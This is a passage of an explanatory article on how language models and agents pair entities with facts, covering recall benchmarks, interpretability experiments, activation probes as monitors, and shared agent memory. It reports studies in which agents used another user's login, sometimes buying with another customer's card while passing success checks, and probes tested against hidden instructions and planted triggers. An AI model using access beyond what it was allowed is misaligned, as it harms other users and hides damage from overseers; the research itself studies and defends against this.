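The two laboratories use different versions and lengths of the test, so only scores from the same laboratory are comparable. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across reasoning-length settings, which may be higher than its score at the default setting.

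Progress has still been fast. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, a page that tracks published scores, lists GPT-5 first among nine models on the easier version with two targets in 128,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 95.2%, against an average of 52.8%. GPT-6 Astra now scores slightly higher than GPT-5 did, with eight targets in at least four times as much text. In the longest conversations, its shortfall from a perfect score was only about a seventh of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

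All eight of Ravulapalli and Chadha's small models scored 31% or less with a list of eight pairs and 256 tokens of filler. GPT-6 Astra picks out one of eight near-identical replies almost every time in a text at least 2,000 times as long as that filler. The tasks differ, but it would be a mistake to apply the limits of 3 to 24 pairs to current frontier models.

It is less clear how many pairings those models can handle. MRCR stops at eight targets, so a score near 100% shows only that their limit on this task is above eight, while a shop might have 200 open promises. MRCR also identifies each target by its place in a series, whereas an assistant usually has to find a promise by the customer's name. Measuring a *K*₅₀ curve for a frontier model would require lists of hundreds or thousands of similar promises.

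Nothing in an MRCR conversation changes after the model has read it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on MRCR in the shorter of OpenAI's two ranges, but it got most questions wrong in Guo and colleagues' test, where it had to work out the current state from a long log of changes. Frontier models have become very good at finding one of a few similar entries, but a high score on that task gives little assurance that they can keep track of which promises are still open.

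### Mixing up colours and shapes

Vision models make errors that look more like those in human experiments. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) were among the first to give such models tasks from research on human attention. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

In one task, the models had to say whether a picture contained a green circle among red ones. They were always right, even with 50 red circles. In a harder version, they had to look for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape was enough to identify it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. People show a similar difference between the two tasks when they have to answer quickly. The number of objects alone can't explain the drop in accuracy, since the easy version had just as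 many.

When counting, the models were similarly usually right with up to five objects and much less accurate with six or more. People can tell at a glance how many objects there are up to roughly four to six. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape and worst when all the objects looked the same, as expected if similar objects interfere with each other.

The researchers then asked the models to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet. A model that mixes up which colour goes with which shape may report a yellow X that isn't there. The models made more errors when scenes had more triplets, and so did four image generators, including DALL-E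 3, when asked to draw such scenes.

This fits the idea of conjunction errors, but the measure doesn't isolate them. It counts the edits needed to turn the model's list into the correct one, so a missing object counts as well as an invented yellow X. Scenes with many triplets also tend to use fewer colours and shapes, which makes their objects more alike overall. A control like Treisman and Schmidt's, with displays whose features can't recombine into the target, would strengthen the case that vision models make conjunction errors.

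### The geometry behind the errors

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked inside three open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. To find a direction for "red" in a model's activations, they averaged the activations for many images of red objects, subtracted the average over all images and scaled the result to length one. They then tested whether the model uses this direction. If **v**ᴿ is the direction for red, **v**ᴮ the direction for blue and **h** an activation, the new activation is

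**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**v**ᴿ)**v**ᴿ + (**h**·**v**ᴿ)**v**ᴮ.

The second term removes the red, and the third adds the same amount of blue. After this change, Qwen described a photograph of a red rose as blue, and its answer remained fluent and on topic. The directions worked on the photograph even though they came from simple coloured shapes.

In a visual search task and a task about which colours are most alike, Savietto and colleagues found that the models made more errors, or were less confident, when the directions for the features in a scene overlapped more. The rose experiment shows that the directions affect what the model reports, but the link between overlap and errors is only a correlation. Similar colours might cause both the overlap and the errors. To show that overlap causes the errors, researchers would have to move two directions apart and see whether the errors became rarer.

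The overlap may occur because the models represent colour and shape separately. A model that has one direction for "yellow" and another for "X" can describe a yellow X even if it never saw one in training, but it can also attach the yellow to the wrong object. Campbell and colleagues therefore argue that these binding errors are evidence that a model has reusable parts. A model that stored every coloured shape as an indivisible whole couldn't recombine their colours and shapes.

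People reduce the risk by looking at one object at a time, but the vision models in these experiments process the whole scene at once. When Campbell and colleagues changed the input for a set of visual puzzles to reduce interference between the objects, the models did better. This suggests that part of their difficulty was in seeing the objects rather than reasoning about them. An assistant that reads photographed order forms might likewise do better with one form per image.

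The problem also doesn't seem to be built into transformers. *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, a 2026 conference paper, examines CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers so that a program can match them. CLIP recognises "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" but often can't match a picture to the caption that pairs them correctly. The information is present, though, because a probe can recover the objects from the image's numbers alone, or from the caption's. The two halves of the model appear to combine features in different, overly complicated ways, so their numbers don't match for combinations that weren't in the training data. Small transformers trained from scratch on enough combinations learned a simpler rule that also worked for new ones.

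### How far the comparison with people goes

Earlier tests of language models had suggested a human-like limit. In the *N*-back task, a model reads a series of letters and has to say whether each matches the letter *N* places earlier. Models get much worse at this as *N* increases. Gong and Zhang proposed that self-attention might be the cause in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*.

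*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with human memory. It found that a range of general-purpose models got worse as the number of items rose, and that recent items and the overall mix of items biased their answers, as happens in people. Models with better working memory also did better on standard benchmarks, much as working memory correlates with general intelligence in people. But a two-layer transformer trained on the tasks solved them perfectly, so attention doesn't by itself impose the limit, at least at the loads tested.

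Other signatures of human memory are missing or go the other way:

| Finding in people | Finding in models | Do they match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall gets worse with more items | The same in nearly every test | Yes |
| Features of different objects recombine | Vision models make more errors where this could happen | Probably |
| People can take in about four to six objects at a glance | Vision models from 2024 were accurate up to about five | Yes, for those models |
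| New pairings usually disrupt old ones more than the reverse | All 39 models recalled the first value better than the latest | No, reversed |
| Recall of the latest value levels off as old ones accumulate | Accuracy kept falling in models tested up to May 2025 | No |
| An instruction to forget old material helps | It made little difference | No |
| Swaps often involve the items nearest the target | In short lists of obligations, neighbours were no likelier than chance | No |

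The human results in the fourth, fifth and sixth rows come from earlier psychological research, because neither Wang and Sun nor Chattaraj and Raj tested people on their own lists. The human result in the fourth row also varies by experiment, and old pairings can interfere more when people have learned them especially well. Someone who read 13,800 entries, as the models did at the highest load, might recall both the first and last values very poorly.

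The last row comes from Ravulapalli and Chadha, who examined which wrong obligation a model gave. It wasn't usually the one listed next to the right entry. In 12 to 19% of errors, it belonged to the entity whose internal representation overlapped most with that of the right entity, compared with 20% expected by chance. An entry's position predicted fairly well whether the model would get it wrong, and errors were less common for earlier entries. This differs from the bias towards recent items that Xiong and colleagues report, possibly because filler separated the list from the question. None of the entities had deliberately similar names, so the result doesn't rule out confusion between two customers called Khan and Kahn, for example.

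Even the signatures that match don't show that models and people share a mechanism. Any system that finds an item by comparing a cue with many labels will tend to make more errors as the number of labels grows, and the attention formula alone predicts this. The median capacity of three in older language models is weaker evidence still, despite its similarity to the three or four items that people can hold in mind. It marks the load at which a model's performance has fallen halfway to chance, and a model that picks at random from the list would score almost as high.

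After a display of coloured discs disappears, a person has only a memory of it, whereas a transformer can consult the whole list it was given again for every word it writes. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* points out that this should remove most of the difficulty of retaining information, but that items may still interfere with one another when a model has to rearrange or update them. On that view, an assistant with a long context could recite every promise it has made and still make mistakes about which ones a day's deliveries have fulfilled.

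Comparing models with people is more useful for designing tests than for predicting scores. Models tend to favour old values, while people usually favour new ones, so a test should ask about both the original and the latest version of each promise. An assistant that remembers Ben's first offer may still give him the wrong discount if the offer has since changed.

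## Experiments inside the network: how models pair entities with facts

Researchers can't tell from recall scores, for example, whether a model has lost a pairing or only failed to retrieve it. To study such questions, they change the model's activations partway through a run and see which answers change. This requires access to the network's internals, so the experiments use open models, usually with short, artificial texts.

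### Swapping activations between two texts

The usual method is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, applied it to texts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries. Suppose the first text puts Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, and the second puts Carol in Italy and Dan in Japan. The steps are:

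1. Run the model on the first text and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second text and save those activations too.
3. In the first set, replace the activations at "France" with those at "Italy", and leave the rest alone.
4. Ask which city each person lives in, and see which answers differ from before.

If the model now puts Alice in Rome and still puts Bob in Bangkok, the activations at "France" carried Alice's country and nothing that affected the answer about Bob. Feng and Steinhardt consistently got this result. If neither answer had changed, the model would not have been using those activations for this task. An intervention can therefore show that the model uses a fact, while a probe can show only that the fact is present in the activations.

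### Binding IDs

Carol lived in Italy in the second text, but Italy ended up with Alice. Feng and Steinhardt's explanation is that the model marks both halves of a pair with the same tag, which they call a binding ID. The first person and first country get one tag and the second person and country get another, whatever their names. Italy kept its first-pair tag, which matched Alice's. The tag isn't simply the word's position in the text, because shifting the activations to other positions hardly changed the answers.

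The tags also turned out to be vectors that the model adds to its representation of each word:

**z**(Alice) = **f**(Alice) + **b**₁

**z**(Bob) = **f**(Bob) + **b**₂

Here **z** is the activation, **f** depends only on the name and **b** only on the tag. To isolate the tags, the researchers subtracted the first person's activation from the second person's and averaged the differences over many texts. The name terms cancel out, which leaves **b**₂ − **b**₁. Adding this difference to Alice's activation and subtracting it from Bob's should swap their tags. The same method works for the countries.

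| Tags swapped | Correct answers about the first person | Correct answers about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The two people's | 0% | 1% |
| The two countries' | 0% | 3% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Feng and Steinhardt could make the model answer with the other person's city almost every time by swapping one set of tags, without changing the text. Swapping both sets restored the right answers, as expected if the model pairs people with cities only by matching their tags. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

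Most of these results come from one model, LLaMA-30B, and texts with two pairs. Every sufficiently large model tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, although a different method was at work on one question-answering task. In these experiments, the closer together two tags were, the harder it was for the model to tell them apart. That could become a problem as the number of pairs grows.

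Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked at what the tags contain. They found a small set of directions in the activations that mainly encodes the order in which entities appear. Moving an activation along these directions changed which attribute the model paired with which entity. They didn't identify the circuits that produce or use this information.

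### Pointers and addresses

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model uses the order. Llama-3-70B-Instruct read stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answered a question about what one character believes a container holds. The model relied on a process the paper calls a lookback. While reading the story, it stores information it may need later (the payload) next to a reference (the address). When it reaches the question, it forms a matching reference (the pointer). Attention compares the pointer with the addresses, as it compares a query with keys, and fetches the payload.

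One of their interventions shows the model using the pointer. In the original story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, and the right answer is tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the run on the second story into the run on the original story, one layer at a time.

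When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activation contained the drink itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage, the activation evidently contained the drink's position in the story but not the drink itself, and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story.

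An assistant could make this kind of mistake even if it had stored every promise correctly, by pointing to the first customer's entry when it needed the second's. But Prakash and colleagues studied only stories with two characters and two objects that the model had answered correctly, so their work explains how the model reaches right answers but doesn't measure how often it points to the wrong entry.

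### Three ways to find an entry

Finding an entry by its order works well with two or three entries. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that models also use two other mechanisms. They distinguish:

- a positional mechanism, which looks for the group at a certain place in the list;
- a lexical mechanism, which looks for the group that contains the name in the question;
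- a reflexive mechanism, which uses a direct pointer to the answer's own token.

On an ordinary question all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers built pairs of texts like these:

| Place in the list | Original text | Second text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
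| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | Tea | Pie |

They copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the original run, just before the model would retrieve its answer. The question in the second text is about the second group, in which Ann loves pie. If the copied activation specifies a place in the list, the model should now answer "jam", which is second in the original. If it specifies the name, the answer should be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original. If it points directly to pie, the answer should be "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean the copying had no effect.

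"Pie" is ambiguous, because the activation might contain the word itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers replaced pie in the second text with cod, which doesn't appear in the original. Copying the activation at the same layer as before didn't produce "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The activation therefore seems to hold first a pointer, which can't retrieve a word that isn't in the text, and only later the word itself.

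A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism because the lexical one can't answer every question. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't include anything about tea, which comes later, so the lexical mechanism can't answer "Who loves tea?". Models relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group and mostly on the lexical one when it came last. "What do we owe Ben?" and "Whom do we owe 15%?" may therefore depend on different mechanisms even when the same line of the records answers both, so a test should ask both.

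Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and ran two of the models on all ten of their tasks. With 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer after patching when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, it determined the answer only about 20% of the time. The remaining answers followed one of the other two mechanisms or came from a group near the one that position indicated.

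The blurring got worse as the list grew. To test whether the number of entities or the length of the text was responsible, the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as a list of 20. The results barely changed, which suggests that the number of entities was responsible.

The 20% comes from trials in which the researchers made the three mechanisms point to different groups, and it is not an accuracy score. Without that interference, the mechanisms agree, and the model can still answer correctly when the positional signal is weak. In a related experiment, Gemma-2-2B answered 98% of questions correctly until the researchers blocked attention from the last token to the name in the question, which cut accuracy to 37%.

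A shop's recall test could therefore show a high score even as one of the signals behind it fades. Recall for customers in the middle of a long list would then depend more on the other two signals, and similar names might weaken the lexical one. These experiments did not test that prediction, since their names and items were all distinct, but it would be easy to test by putting Khan and Kahn in the middle of the list as well as at the ends.

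### How well the combined account works

To see whether the three mechanisms together account for a model's answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of each group *i* in the list:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*ₚ *N*(*i*; *i*ₚ, *σ*²) + *w*ₗ [*i* = *i*ₗ] + *w*ᵣ [*i* = *i*ᵣ]

- *i*ₚ, *i*ₗ and *i*ᵣ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to.
- *N* is a bell curve centred on *i*ₚ. Its width *σ* depends on the place in the list.
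- The square brackets equal 1 for the group in question and 0 for every other group.
- The *w*'s are weights, and those for the lexical and reflexive terms also vary with the place in the list.

The bell curve spreads some of the positional score over neighbouring groups, while each of the other two terms applies to a single group. A softmax, which attention also uses, turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers fitted the formula to part of their patching data from Gemma-2-2B and scored how closely its predictions matched the rest, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical).

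| Formula | Average similarity to the model's probabilities |
| --- | --- |
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but position picks out a single group | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position only, picking out a single group | 0.44 |

The paper describes the top result as 95% agreement. This figure measures how closely two sets of probabilities match, not the share of answers the formula predicts. Still, the older account, in which position picks out exactly one group, did worse than spreading the probability evenly.

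When the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, the lexical mechanism weakened as well. With 10,000 tokens in total, the positional signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this combination could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses a different method and finds separate sets of directions for order and for identity in attention's queries and keys, which supports the idea of several mechanisms.

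### Training data and the choice of mechanism

These mechanisms aren't built into the transformer design. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on lists of two pairs. They then tried to swap the binding IDs, much as Feng and Steinhardt had, and measured how often the model's answer switched to the other pair's (the flip rate). A high flip rate indicates that the network has learned to use binding IDs.

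The flip rate was 100% when any token could serve as an entity in one list and an attribute in another. It fell to 44% when each token had only one of these roles in training, and was 23% for a network trained with only five different tokens. Changing the architecture made no such difference, and a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network with no attention, also reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data matters more than the network's design.

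In a related task, networks had to continue abstract patterns. When tokens had fixed roles in training, the flip rate dropped from 98% to nearly zero, yet accuracy on familiar material stayed close to perfect. Networks with a small vocabulary then failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Similarly, a small model trained on a shop's own records could score well on the usual customers and promises but poorly on unusual pairings. This is less of a worry for large models, which learn from far more varied text.

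Training on images can also change which mechanism a model uses. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method to lists of up to eight objects. Models trained only on text relied on position, while those also trained on images mainly matched content, even when the test was in text. Content matching doesn't depend on list length in the same way, so it should carry over better to longer lists.

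### Position IDs in vision models

Vision models seem to use locations in the picture as tags. In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pictures of coloured shapes with unfinished descriptions and had them add the missing object. If the picture shows a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle and the description mentions the first two, the model should add the green triangle.

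The models did this in three stages, each with its own set of attention heads. The first set found the locations of the objects already mentioned, the second selected the location of the missing object, and the third retrieved the colour and shape at that location. In Qwen2-VL, these stages mostly took place in layers 12–16, 18–19 and 20–27, respectively.

To identify the first set of heads, the researchers swapped two objects' places in the picture, kept the description the same, and ran the model. They then copied the outputs of individual heads from this run into a run with the original picture. Copying the outputs of the right heads made the model more likely to repeat the object already mentioned, as it would if it had looked up the wrong location.

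Assouel and colleagues link the models' binding errors to interference in the first stage, when the model uses an object's features to find its location. When many objects share a colour or shape, a description of one partly fits others, making it harder to locate the right one. This may help explain why Campbell and colleagues found that vision models do worse in such scenes.

### Does overlap between entities explain the errors?

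A competing explanation for binding errors is that a model's activations have limited room. When a model has to represent many entities, their vectors will overlap, and it might confuse those that overlap most. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's coarse sweep of 29 models, capacity was higher where entity vectors overlapped less. But those models come from only ten families, and models in the same family have a lot in common, so the correlation is weak evidence about the cause.

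Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore tested whether overlap predicts errors on individual trials within a model. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions based only on an entry's position scored between 0.593 and 0.843 in the seven models tested. Adding overlap barely changed the scores, with differences between −0.0005 and +0.0048.

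This is evidence against overlap between the entities' own vectors, but their tags could still overlap, which is closer to what Feng and Steinhardt found when they moved binding IDs together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that as a list grew, activations for groups in the middle became harder to tell apart by position. The position effect could therefore be a kind of overlap too, between the positions "seventh" and "eighth" rather than between the entities Ben and Chloe.

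The two sets of experiments also aren't directly comparable, since Ravulapalli and Chadha found an advantage only for entries near the start, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a strong positional signal at both ends. These results are a reason to shuffle the list between trials when testing an agent, because the agent may be unusually unlikely to mix up a customer who always comes first.

### Reading pairs directly from activations

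If a model's activations contain the right pairs, software could read them out and compare them with what the agent is about to do. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a method for reading them out. An ordinary probe might detect that a text mentions Ben, Chloe and 15%, while a propositional probe also identifies which person the 15% belongs to.

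It starts with simple probes that scan the activations for names, countries, jobs and foods. For each fact they find, the method picks the name with the highest binding score, which it bases on the product

**z**ₙᵀ **H** **z**ᶠ,

where **z**ₙ is the activation at the name, **z**ᶠ is the activation at the fact, and **H** is a matrix that picks out the parts of the activations that hold the tags. To find **H**, the researchers took texts with two pairs and moved the tags to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess between the two answers. They then worked out which combinations of small changes, one at a name and one at a fact, would bring the right answers back.

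Feng and colleagues tested the probes on Tulu-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, using texts that gave two people's countries, jobs and favourite foods. Although trained on simple template sentences, the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, scoring within 10% of what the researchers got by asking the model directly.

The researchers tested the method on cases where the model answers wrongly, which they created with instructions hidden in the text, training that planted a hidden trigger, and jobs that invite gender stereotypes. In all three, the pairs read from the activations were more accurate than the model's answers. But these tests involved deliberate or systematic distortions in texts with two people, not mix-ups among many. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a related way to monitor pairs, using a set of directions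 that kept its structure when the text was shuffled.

### Could a probe flag a mix-up before the agent acts?

The most direct evidence comes from *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), which examined trials that models got wrong on lists of eight entities and obligations with a little filler. Across 14 models with enough errors to measure, a probe found the right obligation on about 32% of those trials on average, against 12.5% by chance. When the researchers changed only the entity in the question, the probe's reading usually changed accordingly, so it wasn't just detecting which words were present.

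On some failed trials, then, the probe can still read the right pairing from inside the network. To detect errors, Ravulapalli and colleagues computed a score from the probe's confidence and whether its answer matched the model's. If the probe is 80% confident in an answer, the score is +0.8 when the model gives the same answer and −0.8 when it gives another. A low score suggests an error.

On average, this raised AUROC by 0.079 compared with the model's own confidence. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Compared with entropy, the gain was only 0.025, and its confidence interval included zero. Entropy needs no probe, so it is the simpler choice unless the operator also wants to know what the right answer might be.

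The researchers also used the probe to correct the model, pushing the activation towards the probe's answer when the two disagreed. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points, and Pythia-1.4B went from 32% to 75%. In a separate test with six models, they wrote the probe's pairing into the text just before the question, which raised accuracy by about 20 points on average. Unlike Karim and colleagues' reminders, these didn't require knowing the right pairing in advance, because the probe read it from the model's own activations.

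Automatic correction looks much less useful for a model that is already reliable. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which started at 89% accuracy, pushing the activation fixed 38% of the wrong answers but spoiled 3% of the right ones. Because right answers were about eight times as common, accuracy rose by only 2 points. If an assistant got 99% of its promises right and the rates stayed the same, the correction would fix about 4 errors in every 1,000 promises and cause about 30 new ones. Having the alarm pause the action and trigger a check against the shop's records would be safer.

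Promises that change are a further problem, because the probe did little better than chance on failed trials when a later instruction overwrote a pairing. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B doesn't consistently encode the full current state in its activations after a series of changes, so a probe may have no up-to-date state to read. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traces how models handle a change, but only for a single swap between labelled boxes. An alarm built on present methods would therefore be least reliable after a promise changes, such as when the shop raises Ben's discount from 10% to 15% or cancels it.

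Ravulapalli and colleagues tested single-word answers to artificial questions, and they propose testing a real agent's run next. A refund involves a customer, an account, an amount and a condition, often spread over many tokens, and a monitor would have to check all of them. The monitor would also need the model's activations while the agent is running, which a shop using another company's closed model usually can't get.

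## Agents that serve several users

A shop's AI assistant will probably save its promises as notes and search them when a customer writes, rather than keep them all in one long context. If it then gives Chloe a discount it promised to Ben, the search may have fetched the wrong note, the note may have been missing Ben's name, or the model may have applied a correctly labelled note to the wrong customer. These faults need different fixes, and a count of errors doesn't show which one occurred.

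### How often another person's record turns up

So and colleagues measured how often a search fetches the wrong person's record. They used AppWorld, a simulated environment in which 99 people have accounts with apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. They put all 763 logins from those people's histories into one shared store, one login per note. For each of 414 tasks, software searched the store using the current user's name and the task, then added the five best matches to the agent's prompt.

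Those five notes included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% depending on the search method, the style of the notes and the number of notes, and only giving each user a separate store reduced it to zero. High figures are to be expected, since about 99 in 100 notes belonged to other users. The store always held notes for all 99 users, so the study doesn't show how quickly exposure would rise as a shop went from three customers to thirty.

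Even a well-maintained memory can supply facts about the wrong person when people share a first name. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested a memory that supplies facts for unfinished messages such as "the standup with Alex is at". Another person's answer reached the prompt in 145 of 1,200 requests (12%). All 145 were among the 223 requests whose first name matched more than one person, so the rate for those was 65%. In 94 of the 145 cases, the right fact ranked first and a namesake's fact ranked lower, so checking only the top result would have missed the error.

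The search did worst on 60 requests for which the store held no answer about the right person. Every ordinary search method returned another person's answer of the same kind. A rule that returned nothing unless a result matched both the person and the kind of fact correctly returned nothing for all 60, and it wrongly returned nothing for only 0.2% of the requests in the main test. But the rule relied on a list of the six kinds of fact in the store, and a version without the list failed on all 60. A shop could write such a list (refunds, discounts, delivery dates) more easily than the maker of a general-purpose assistant could.

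Search also causes most of the errors in group chats. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, generated long workplace conversations and asked questions on behalf of particular people in them. The right answer can depend on who asks, since "token" may mean a piece of text to one team and a login credential to another. The best memory system answered 46.0% correctly. BM25, a decades-old method that ranks messages by the words they share with the question, got 43.2% and beat four of the five agent memory systems. When a decision had changed during the conversation, no system got more than 27.1% right. (The scores are low partly by design, because the researchers kept only questions that a simpler search-based agent had got wrong.)

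Yang, Lai and colleagues also sorted the errors on questions that had an answer. Depending on the system, the model never received the message containing the answer for 41 to 79% of these questions. For another 7 to 24%, the model had the message but still answered wrongly. Mis-binding can account for at most that 7 to 24%, and probably much less, since the figure includes every other kind of reasoning error.

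### From a login in the prompt to a changed account

An agent that sees another person's login doesn't have to use it. So and colleagues therefore recorded exposure (the login reaches the prompt), behaviour (the agent acts in the other person's account) and state (something in that account changes) as separate events. In AppWorld the three are linked by

P(account changes) = P(exposure) × P(use, given exposure) × P(change, given use).

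The formula works there because an agent can get another person's login only from its prompt, and because the audit covers only records that no one but the account holder can change. If users could edit each other's files, an agent might do damage without using the wrong login.

Agents rarely used another person's login in ordinary retrieval. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash did so in none of 60 tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the same logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 tasks with the second kind of notes. Agents in AppWorld can look up the current user's password, so they always had a safe alternative.

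The test mentioned earlier, in which another person's login replaced the user's own, was a stress test to find out what makes agents use the wrong login. The researchers changed the login for one app and left the rest of the memory accurate. According to the heading, the logins came from "my previous sessions" and the agent could use them directly. Without any memory, no agent entered the wrong account. With this memory, seven agents each entered it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs (80 to 94%) and changed something in it in 4 to 15 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 was given the wrong login in all 35 runs by design, used it in 31, and changed the account in 15 of those, or 43% of all runs.

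The researchers chose the most dangerous arrangement they could to measure the effect of wording, so these figures don't estimate how often deployed agents enter the wrong account. They also note that an agent that follows such a heading is arguably doing as it was told. The test does show which conditions matter. Misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet when the researchers put the user's own login back beside the other person's.

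Misuse also fell when the notes held three other people's logins for the app instead of one, from 31 runs to 10 for DeepSeek and to 3 for Sonnet. This is presumably because three usernames for one app make it obvious that the notes concern several people. So more competing records don't always make a mix-up more likely, and when the right record is missing, one plausible wrong record may be worse than several.

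Ordinary success checks missed some of the damage. In 29 runs, an agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's login. In one of these runs, the agent bought the earbuds its user had asked for, but paid with another customer's saved card and sent them to that customer's address. The run still passed all nine tests. A state audit, which compares the accounts before and after a run, revealed the purchase. Even the audit undercounts harm, because most of the misuse in Gmail was reading somebody else's mail, which leaves the accounts unchanged.

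### What the owner's name changes

The same stress test varied how the memory described the other person's login. A plain record gave the app, username and password. Another version added the account owner's name at the end of the line. Two more versions used a sentence about an earlier session, with or without the words "for Norman Smith". The table shows how many of 35 runs entered the other person's account:

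| Agent | Record, no owner | Record, owner at the end | Sentence, no owner | Sentence that names the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The last two columns differ only in the owner's name. Adding 60 pairs of runs from another set of tasks gives the totals mentioned earlier, 92 and 1 out of 305. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 contribute almost nothing to the difference because they rarely acted on the sentence even without a name.

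When the usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused a login in 17 of 35 runs if its owner wasn't named and in none if the owner was named. So agents weren't just noticing that a name didn't fit an email address. Labelling only the other person's login this way worked as well as labelling them all. The agent also needs to know whom it is serving. When the prompt left out the current user's details, agents misused clearly labelled logins in 9 of 95 runs, compared with 1 of 390 when it included them.

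Agents mostly treated the name they read as correct. When the researchers wrote the current user's name on the other person's login, DeepSeek used that login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. When the false name was in a field at the start of a plain record, DeepSeek used the login in 32 runs and Sonnet in 30, about as often as with no name.

In the second column, Sonnet used another person's login in 28 of 35 runs, even though the record named its owner correctly. This may be mis-binding, or Sonnet may have understood whose login it was and followed the heading's invitation to use it. Asking the agent to state the owner before it acts would help to separate the two explanations. In the follow-up tests where the sentence itself named the other person, there was no misuse in 720 runs. With logins for two to six apps, usually including one from another person, current agents hardly ever mis-bind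 a clearly labelled record, but nobody has run the same test with fifty apps.

### One user's habits applied to everyone

An assistant's notes can also lead it to apply one user's preferences to another. Suppose Ben buys for a business and asks the assistant to quote prices without tax. If the assistant saves the rule without noting that it is Ben's, it may quote Chloe a price lower than the one she will pay.

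Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this unintentional cross-user contamination in *No Attacker Needed*. They wrote 34 reasonable instructions of this kind and, for each one, stored an exchange in which a user gave it to the agent. Then they gave the agent a related task from another user, which it could always do correctly without the stored exchange. In two tests on hospital databases (MIMIC-III and eICU), the agent searched a store of earlier questions and the code that answered them. In a third, set in a simulated Slack workspace, it read the whole shared conversation. The stored exchange changed the outcome in 57 to 71% of the later users' runs.

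The researchers sorted the instructions into three types. They also tried a sanitiser, a language model that rewrites each exchange before the agent saves it. It keeps the reusable content, removes personal preferences and local rules, and saves nothing if it can't separate them. The table gives contamination rates before and after sanitising:

| Type | Example | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
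| Semantic | "Last year" means the past 12 months | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
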